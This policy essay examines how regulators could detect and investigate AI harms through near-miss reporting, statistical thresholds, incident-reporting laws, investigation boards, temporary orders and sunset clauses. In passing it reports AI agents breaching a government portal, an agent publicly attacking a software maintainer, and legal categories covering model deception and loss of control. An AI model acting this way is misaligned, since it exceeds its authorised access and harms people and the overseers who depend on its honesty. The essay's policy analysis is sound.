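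Near misses help reveal a worsening problem because they are far more common than accidents. Suppose an airport has one crash for every 100 close calls, and close calls rise from 50 to 100 a year. The expected number of crashes rises from one every two years to one a year. That change would take many years to detect in the crash record but only months in the near-miss count, provided that pilots had not simply become more willing to report.

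AI laws do not require companies to report most near misses, so companies would have to report them voluntarily, as pilots do, to a recipient that does not punish them. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems both produce safety lessons and hold companies accountable, because the threat of fines discourages honest reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

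### Signals in drug-safety reports

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares 11 American reporting systems. In the system for medicines, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about suspected side effects, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. The rules treat new harms differently from familiar ones. A manufacturer has 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label, but it can put known reactions into periodic reports. This is sensible if somebody analyses the periodic reports.

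The analysis is difficult because the agency rarely knows how many people took a drug or how many reactions went unreported. One solution is to look at the mix of reports instead of the number. The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of a product's reports that concern a particular harm with the same share for all other products. Suppose an agency collects reports about chatbots:

| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | All reports |
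|---|---|---|---|
| Product under review | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Self-harm makes up 30 of the 1,000 reports on the product (3 per cent) and 60 of the 10,000 reports on its rivals (0.6 per cent), a ratio of 5. If the product had the same mix of reports as its rivals, the agency would expect six self-harm reports instead of 30.

A ratio of 5 can also arise by chance, since a single self-harm report among 33 would give about the same figure. In 2001 researchers at Britain's medicines regulator therefore proposed counting a ratio as a signal only if it is at least 2, rests on at least three reports, and has a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the numbers depart from chance) of at least 4. In the example the chi-squared value is above 60.

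The ratio doesn't need exposure data, because a product with ten times as many users should get ten times as many reports of every sort. But it measures harm only indirectly, through reports. If the company raises its prices and 1,000 customers complain, self-harm's share falls to 30 of 2,000 reports and the ratio drops to 2.5, although the chatbot is no safer. A news story about a suicide can push the ratio up by prompting other families to come forward.

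The ratio also does not flag a harm that rival products share. If 300 of the 10,000 reports on other chatbots concerned self-harm, the ratio would be 1 and no product would stand out. This matters for AI because many products run on the same few models. A regulator would have to compare chatbots with something else, such as search engines, or compare this year's reports with last year's.

### How many cases should raise an alarm

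The simplest way to monitor a familiar harm is to set a threshold for the number of cases each month. Suppose an agency expects 4 cases a month of some AI failure. If the cases are independent, the Poisson distribution gives a 0.8 per cent chance of 10 or more in a month. An agency that investigates whenever the count reaches 10 would therefore have a false alarm about once in ten years.

An agency tracking 100 harms separately would have about ten false alarms a year with this threshold, even though it looks strict for a single harm. Reports also arrive in clusters, for example after a television programme, so counts vary more than the Poisson distribution implies. An agency may therefore need a higher threshold.

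If twice as many people use the system, the agency should expect 8 cases a month even though the system is as safe as before. The chance of 10 or more cases in a month, and so of a false alarm, rises to 28 per cent.

| Use | Risk per use | Cases expected | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 4 | 0.8% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 8 | 28% |
| Unchanged | Doubled | 8 | 28% |
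| Halved | Doubled | 4 | 0.8% |

Doubling a system's use raises the expected count as much as doubling its risk. If use halves while the risk doubles, the count will probably not trigger an alarm, although each remaining user is in more danger. An agency that knows use has doubled can raise its threshold to 16, which brings the chance of a false alarm back to 0.8 per cent. An agency without usage figures has to choose between frequent false alarms and missing real changes. This is why NHTSA's delay in asking Tesla for its mileage in each driving mode mattered.

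Monthly thresholds are also bad at catching slow deterioration. If the true rate rises from 4 to 6 cases a month, the count reaches 10 in only about 8 per cent of months. A yearly threshold works better. The agency would expect 48 cases a year at the old rate, and a threshold of 66 would again give a 0.8 per cent chance of a false alarm. At the new rate of 72 a year, the total would reach the threshold 78 per cent of the time, but the agency may not learn of the problem until the year is over.

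### Missing reports

Reporting systems and thresholds depend on how many cases people report. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that typically 94 per cent of adverse drug reactions went unreported, and about 85 per cent even for serious reactions. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation reporting captures 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

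Most harms from AI are harder to recognise than a bird strike, which a pilot usually notices. They are more like a rash that a doctor may not realise was caused by a drug. A rejected job applicant, like many suspects identified by face recognition, may not know that software played any part. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) adds that companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" to describe how developers see most hazards first but have the least reason to report them.

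Underreporting is a greater problem when the reporting rate changes than when it stays constant. If 6 per cent of cases always reach the agency, the count still doubles when harm doubles, though the smaller numbers make the change harder to see. But if publicity raises the rate from 6 to 12 per cent, the count doubles even if harm stays the same.

An agency benefits from having several reporting channels, since the same event may reach it through more than one. In the wildlife data, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports from professionals and reports from the public. They found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

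### One extraordinary case or many small ones

Regulators also have to decide which events people must report. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Union's financial rules take opposite approaches.

Under the WHO's International Health Regulations, governments must notify the organisation of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype, because a single case could mean the start of an epidemic. For anything else, officials answer four questions, one of which is whether the event is unusual or unexpected. These rules are good for catching first cases, but they would not lead officials to report a familiar disease that becomes slightly more common each month unless its spread became serious or unusual.

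The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer failures. A firm must also look for smaller failures that belong together. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), minor incidents count as one major incident if:

- they happened at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
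- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

All firms except the smallest must check for repeated small failures every month. The Commission reasons that such failures can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

Suppose a bank's payment service, with 2 million customers, fails in March and again in June because of the same software fault. Each failure lasts an hour, affects a different 60,000 customers and costs €60,000. Neither failure counts as major on its own, because the thresholds include 100,000 customers and €100,000 in costs. Together they exceed both thresholds, so the bank has to report them. An EU regulation on cybersecurity, reproduced by Springlex (2024), applies much the same test but adds up only the financial losses.

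DORA's rule is the closest legal equivalent to a threshold for repeated failures, but each firm applies it only to its own incidents. If ten banks each had one small failure because of the same supplier, none would have a recurring incident. Thousands of firms may depend on one AI model, so a regulator would need to combine their reports to find repeated failures. Even then, a firm might not know the root cause well enough to name it.

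### A test on real AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues combined both approaches in eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident requires an international response. The criteria include a short list of events that require immediate escalation, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a step that groups incidents with the same root cause. They considered novelty as a separate criterion but decided it was not sufficient by itself.

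They then worked through ten incidents by hand. The criteria escalated five, raised a lower-level alert for two and discarded three.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | AI-assisted espionage; Grok's sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; the seeding of disinformation into AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
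| Discard | A ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a violent user |

The deepfake and psychological harm cases best show the effect of grouping similar incidents. At the peak, users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour with Grok, but a single image would score only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the threshold for escalation. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but each conversation alone also fell below the threshold. Both cases met the criteria for escalation only because the grouping step allowed the researchers to judge the incidents together.

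The evidence for this result is limited because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the outcomes themselves, and ten cases are too few to establish an error rate. Their method also requires a severity of 4 to escalate on these grounds, but they report that neither of the two cases reached 4 in any single category of harm. They escalated both because they judged each pattern severe as a whole, which another team might not have done.

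Grouping does not settle how to respond to ongoing harm. If half a million people show signs of distress every week, a rule that triggers an alert whenever harm is present will do so constantly, and officials will learn to ignore the alerts. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would need to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots, and set limits. Otherwise each company will in effect choose its own baseline.

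This kind of tolerance applies the monthly threshold from the example above to company data. Like that threshold, it can detect change but cannot show whether the starting level was acceptable. If regulators base the normal level on the industry's first year of reports, they may treat a high rate of harm as normal.

### What the AI laws would catch

The reporting duties in four recent laws differ more in their deadlines than in how they treat repeated harm.

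| Law | What a company must report | Usual deadline | Whether small cases add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Only for one operator's unlawful practice across several countries |
| California's SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days | No |
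| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours | No |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the AI model, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or evading human control. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations over a year would therefore probably not qualify, and neither would a cyber breach that caused documented distress to 10,000 people, an example from Gomez and colleagues.

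Illinois largely copied this approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed* lists weight theft "that results in death or bodily injury" and harm from a catastrophic risk among the events that developers must report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, as in California and New York, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from already public information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

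These three laws deal with disasters caused by the most advanced models, so it would be unfair to fault them for not covering wrongful arrests or invented citations. But they can also leave early signs of a disaster unreported. Under California's deception clause, as with the WHO's list, one case is enough even if nobody is hurt. The other triggers require harm, and by the state's account even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet them.

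The forms would also make a pattern of failures hard to see. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a report in Illinois must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. California requires the same four items. Neither list includes the number of earlier similar events or the number of users. Illinois also lets members of the public report, but only the same critical incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first yearly report on such incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

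The EU's definition is broader. One death or one breach of a duty that protects fundamental rights can be a serious incident, so a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition match might qualify once the postponed duties on high-risk systems apply. But the software's maker would first have to learn of the arrest, then decide whether it breached one of many legal duties, for which there is no practical checklist. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), confirms that the Act contains no duty to report less serious failures, or ordinary "incidents".

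The Act comes closest to adding up cases in its rule on "widespread infringements". One form is an unlawful practice by a single operator that harms people's collective interests in at least three EU countries at once, and companies have two days to report it. This could cover a deepfake app that breaks the law across Europe, but not ten apps from ten companies or a lawful product that harms a few people in each country.

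A separate Californian law on companion chatbots may produce more useful numbers. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The figure doesn't measure harm to users, and it could rise because of better detection, more users or more distress. But officials could compare it from year to year, and none of the four laws above requires such a figure.

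### Wider duties without a flood of reports

Gailmard and colleagues warn that broader definitions of a reportable incident can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports and hide the serious ones. They recommend compulsory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events at first, with voluntary reports for the rest. This protects the agency's time, but most repeated small harms would then be left to voluntary reporting, where reports are most likely to be missing.

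An agency can avoid the choice by asking for totals instead of individual reports. Each quarter, a company could report its number of users and how many failures of each type it had confirmed, and send a full report only when a total passes a threshold. Carmakers have sent NHTSA totals of complaints and claims since the early 2000s. Totals are not enough if the agency sorts related failures into separate categories, as happened with the General Motors ignition switch.

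Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, instead proposes tying reports to a developer's own safety claims. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer would write out its argument that the model is safe. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If it had claimed that the model could not help an amateur find and exploit software flaws, it would have to report even one amateur who used the model to do so, whether or not anyone had been harmed.

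Ortega would require developers to report evidence that contradicts their claims only when it concerns threats to national security. The same rule would also suit frequent small harms if the claims contained numbers. For example, a company that had claimed to handle 99 per cent of conversations with suicidal users properly would have to report a fall to 97 per cent. The weakness is that developers write the claims, and vague claims are hard to contradict.

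### Reports that nobody added up

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA already had evidence of the danger. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial aircraft and a helicopter came close to each other near the airport. They came extremely close on 85 of those occasions, Flying reported. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said, according to FlightGlobal.

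The FAA had mostly examined the close calls one at a time to see whether somebody had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Staff told investigators that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad. Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025) reports that members of Congress apparently did not know about the close-call data when Congress added ten daily flights to the airport in 2024. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from its own local controllers. The board included the failure to review the available data in its official finding of probable cause.

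Eighty-five close calls look more conclusive in hindsight than they did when aircraft were landing safely every few minutes. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gives one reason people at the airport could have grown used to them. Controllers often let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight, and they expected this to work again because it had worked so many times.

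A statistical alarm might not have helped either. The 85 events amount to about two a month, and if that rate held steady, an alarm for increases would never have gone off. Someone had to judge whether two a month was tolerable at all, given that each event could have killed everyone on an airliner. Six weeks after the crash, the NTSB recommended a fairly simple remedy, which was to close one stretch of the helicopter route whenever airliners were using the runway it crossed.

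## Investigation bodies, temporary measures and later review

After the collision near Reagan National Airport, American officials responded in stages. The FAA first restricted helicopters around the airport and held other flights whenever a helicopter had to pass, according to The Journal's *NTSB urges ban on some helicopter flights at Washington airport*. The NTSB then made its recommendation on the helicopter route, followed by its full findings about a year after the crash. Congress was slowest, and on 27 July 2026 the NTSB's chair was still urging it to end a months-long standoff over rival safety bills, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*.

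Taking quick, reversible steps first and passing permanent law last would suit a first-of-a-kind AI incident, when officials have to decide before they know much about the risk.

### What a temporary pause is worth

Suppose an AI product injures somebody in a new way. There is a 20 per cent chance that a fault will go on causing 10 million euros of harm a month for two years, and an 80 per cent chance that the injury was a fluke. Withdrawing the product costs 3 million euros a month. A three-month investigation would show which is true. The table gives the expected net benefit over the two years, in millions of euros, for a 20 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of a fault.

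| Choice | 20% chance of a fault | 40% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ban for the full two years | −24 | 24 |
| Suspend, investigate, then decide | 26.4 | 61.8 |
| Investigate without suspending, then decide | 29.4 | 58.8 |

Most of the gain comes from investigating and being able to revise the decision. The suspension itself is worthwhile only if the harm expected each month exceeds the monthly cost, which in this example requires a probability above 30 per cent. The example assumes that investigators find a clear answer at no cost. If they never find one, officials must again choose between a ban and no action.

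### Investigators who do not regulate

The NTSB began inside the US Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew landed the plane. The board recommended changes, but the FAA let the manufacturer make them voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. Critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice, and Congress made the board independent in 1975, according to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010).

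Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident. The board chooses which road crashes to investigate, and its choices have included the Uber and Tesla crashes. It sends a team to the scene and can compel people to hand over evidence. Manufacturers and the FAA help establish the facts, but FAA staff take no part in deciding the probable cause. Nobody may use the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information.

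The Dutch Safety Board, which started work in 2005 after a fireworks explosion and a café fire, covers almost every sector. It must investigate some accidents, including those in aviation, and chooses others itself. This broad remit allowed it to publish studies of driver-assistance systems in 2019 and software vulnerabilities in 2021 without waiting for a new law. Its staff can enter premises and demand documents, but its reports cannot be used as evidence in court. A public body that receives a recommendation has six months to state its position and may reject it. A similar body could investigate a recurring AI harm as easily as a first case.

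The responsible authorities have implemented over 80 per cent of the NTSB's more than 10,000 recommendations, according to a report to Congress cited by McCray and colleagues. That figure counts a new warning label the same as a redesigned cockpit and does not show how long adoption took. The board may also avoid making recommendations that it expects others to reject.

Some important recommendations are not followed. Not all carmakers followed the NTSB's 2017 recommendation on systems like Autopilot. In February 2026 the NTSB objected that the ALERT Act, a bill on the Washington collision, would not fully implement the board's recommendations. An NTSB simulation had found that a cockpit alert system would have first warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact.

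Separating the investigator from the regulator has other drawbacks. Arizona suspended Uber eight days after the fatal crash, while the board took 20 months to reach its findings. The board also needs its own experts, and its staff fell from 445 in the 2024 financial year to 412 in June 2025. The board does not have to weigh what its recommendations would cost, so a regulator that adopted all of them might sometimes overreact. The regulator's freedom to refuse recommendations is therefore useful, even though it also lets the regulator neglect them.

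Balleisen names the American and Dutch boards as possible models for learning from crises, and *Policy Shock* likewise proposes standing expert investigators. A government can instead appoint a commission after each disaster, but it will probably do so only after famous ones, and the commission would have to find staff while the evidence is disappearing.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

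In 2024 Dixon and Frase recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. Congress began to consider the idea after the break-ins of 2026, and in September Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, with at most three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses, but it would not assign fault or take part in enforcement.

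The board would mainly deal with attacks by AI agents on federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is probably neither, so the board might have had to treat that break-in as a near miss or a weakness in the AI supply chain. Wrongful arrests and deaths linked to chatbots would fall outside its remit.

A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The next day 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety. It plans to gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after AI security incidents (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Neither bill had become law by early December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and would then have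 to be reintroduced.

A board also needs protection from the government that created it. President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, and in 2024 it published a report that severely criticized Microsoft's security failures. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A statute giving members fixed terms, as Markey proposes, would make such dismissals harder.

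Investigators also need to know that an incident has happened. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's social services agency. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and, according to Australia's prime minister, told his government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) pairs independent investigations with compulsory reports of near misses and rules on what data developers must keep. It notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an outside investigation even when a company reports an incident.

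The voluntary federal guidance published in October asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find root causes before they restart a system. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety engineer. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early. *A proposal for an incident regime* (2025) proposes instead a single agency that could both investigate a threat to national security and order AI companies to change their security procedures. Such an agency could get faults fixed sooner, but companies would have more to fear from reporting to it candidly.

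States could start on a smaller scale. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* (2026) describes a plan for Utah, which exempts some AI companies from rules while it watches how their products perform. Companies in the programme would pledge to publish investigation findings. Utah already has some leverage because companies that want the exemption have a reason to cooperate.

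### Temporary orders

Under European privacy law, in urgent cases, a national authority can issue a temporary order against a company that another country's authority normally supervises. The order applies only in the issuing authority's own country and lasts at most three months. To keep it in place longer, the authority must ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together all the national authorities.

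The European Data Protection Board has both rejected and supported making temporary bans final. In May 2021 Hamburg's data protection authority temporarily barred Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, but in July the board found that Hamburg had not proved an infringement or shown the urgency needed for a final order. In July 2023 Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from using personal data for certain targeted advertising, and in October the board backed a permanent ban and extended it across the European Economic Area. In both cases the first authority acted quickly, and a body with less of a stake in defending its decision then reviewed it.

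Italy's block on ChatGPT ended once OpenAI had made changes. The American order on Anthropic's models was not published, so outsiders could not tell what the company had to show or when the order would end. This could soon matter more, because a House bill introduced after the Hugging Face break-in would make leading companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). If Congress grants this power, it could require each order to expire after a few weeks unless a court or separate board agreed to extend it.

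### Whether scheduled reviews happen

Governments often promise to reconsider their rules later. McCray and colleagues assembled 32 US federal schemes for reconsidering rules and tried to confirm what each had done. Six were policies with a promised review every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any of these reviews had taken place. NHTSA published a series of studies on how well its rules worked, but staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence. Only five of the 32 schemes both gathered new evidence and changed rules.

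One reason is that hardly anybody wants reviews. Officials said their budgets barely covered new rules, and reopening old rules makes them harder to enforce. McCray and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer a bad rule they can plan around to one that changes, while public-interest groups may fear losing if they have to argue the same case repeatedly.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, makes a review harder to skip, since the law ends unless legislators renew it. In the late 1970s, 35 American states adopted sunset reviews of their agencies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, says reviews now typically come every four to twelve years and can end in renewal, renewal with changes, a merger or abolition. The states abolished some agencies, though no major ones, and improved others, but studies of these reviews are few and mostly qualitative. By 1990 many states had stopped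 because the reviews took too much time and money.

The Patriot Act shows that the effect of an expiry date can depend on new information. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The National Security Agency relied on one of the other two to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, a programme Edward Snowden made public in 2013. When that provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and restored it without bulk collection. The deadline forced a vote, but without the leak legislators might have renewed the provision unchanged, as they had before.

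### Planned adaptive regulation

A regulator can also build revision into a rule from the start. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, two of the editors of *Policy Shock*, call this planned adaptive regulation. It works in four steps:

1. The regulator makes an initial rule and records the assumptions behind it.
2. It commits itself to a review, on a fixed date or when a measure such as the accident rate reaches a set level.
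3. It starts collecting the data that the review will need, ideally including comparisons between places with different rules.
4. It keeps, changes or drops the rule in light of the data, then sets the next review.

Officials can decide on the change themselves, or it can follow automatically from a formula. For example, a robotaxi permit might let a company add cars once its injury rate has stayed below a limit for 5 million miles.

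American air quality regulation is the best-developed example of scheduled review. Under a law passed in 1977, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Its scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy staff then advise the head of the agency on whether to change the standard. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, timed to inform later reviews.

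The reviews changed what the government regulated as well as how strictly. The first particle standard covered total dust and soot. Research then linked illness more closely to smaller particles, so the EPA changed the standard to cover those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a separate standard for those under 2.5 micrometres. Figures cited by McCray and colleagues imply that controlling particles produced about two thirds of the estimated benefits of all federal regulation.

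Reviews often came late, and several began only after groups had sued. Politics also continued to influence them. In December 2020 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. A new administration reopened the decision and cut the limit to 9 in 2024. Planned reviews let regulators consider new evidence, but people still disagree about how much risk to accept.

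McCray and colleagues found that Congress or another outsider had generally imposed such systems on the agencies, and that in all five schemes one group assessed the evidence and another decided on the rule, much as the NTSB advises the FAA. A scheduled review also makes people more willing to pay for research, because they have little reason to study a question that officials regard as closed.

### Romano and Coffee on crisis laws

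The fullest argument about whether crisis laws should expire concerns finance. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), argues that legislators must be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they turn to ready-made proposals, as Kingdon described, including ones meant for other problems. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* adds that such laws are hard to repeal, so regulation tends to increase with each crisis.

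Her main examples are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at large companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. Congress copied Sarbanes-Oxley's costly rule on auditing companies' internal controls from a 1991 banking law, and took eight years to exempt the smallest companies. Dodd-Frank required regulators to write 400 rules, and they had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

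Romano would have such laws expire after five or six years. Before then, an independent panel would judge them against criteria written into the original law, and its proposal would go to a vote even if congressional committees ignored it. Romano and Levin later restated the argument in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021).

John Coffee of Columbia University thinks compulsory expiry dates for crisis laws would favour the industry. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while banks are few, rich and permanently represented. Only a crisis gives politicians enough reason to organise the investors. Once the crisis passes, regulators implement the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and legislators start to dismantle it. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws contain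 mistakes but says these usually disappear quickly, so an expiry date would mostly endanger the useful parts.

Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies also lobby all year round, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also accuses Coffee of inconsistency because he trusts regulators to correct mistakes but says that industry sways them. But both of his claims could be true if companies press to remove any rule that costs them money, whether or not it is a mistake.

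Later events support parts of each argument. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own staff review partly blamed weaker supervision after the 2018 law, which fits Coffee's curve. But Dodd-Frank's lack of a general expiry date did not protect it from being weakened, and eight years is a long time to wait if a rule is mistaken. Romano's own example of the Basel accords, international rules on how much capital banks must hold, also weakens her case. Expert regulators negotiated the accords over years, yet she thinks they made the financial crisis worse, so five more years of evidence would not guarantee a good decision.

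Coffee's argument is strongest when legislators cannot agree. Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70 per cent chance of supporting a law, independently of one another. The chance that all three will support renewing it is 34 per cent, and the chance that all three will support repealing it is under 3 per cent. The law would therefore probably lapse if it had an expiry date, and almost certainly survive if it did not. Real institutions often agree along party lines, which narrows the gap. But something similar happened to the 1994 federal ban on some semi-automatic rifles, which had a ten-year limit. In 2004 a majority of senators voted to add an extension to a bill, but the Senate then rejected the bill and the ban ended. Romano's guaranteed vote would prevent a law from lapsing through neglect, but not through deadlock.

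### Expiry dates for AI rules

Romano's argument applies best to technical rules about advanced models, such as a threshold based on computing power or a test for one kind of misuse. Developers change their methods quickly, so a threshold that is sensible now may be useless in three years. Current laws provide for reviews but not expiry, so an old rule stays in force if its review is late or legislators ignore it. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to reassess its lists of banned and high-risk uses yearly.

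Coffee's argument applies better to people harmed by recurring failures, who are even more scattered than investors. A rule against arresting someone on a face-recognition match alone does not depend on how the software works, so regulators would learn little from letting it expire, and people would lose an important protection if the legislature were too busy to renew it. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties fits both accounts. Romano might see a law written before there was enough evidence, and Coffee might see an industry spared the costs before most of the duties had begun.

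Legislators can also decide who bears the burden of proof. If a safeguard expires unless somebody proves that it works, companies that hold the usage data gain by withholding it. If the safeguard stays in force until the data show that it is unnecessary, they have a reason to publish. For a temporary order, the burden could shift to the regulator after a few months, so that a regulator that had not asked for the data could not keep extending the order.
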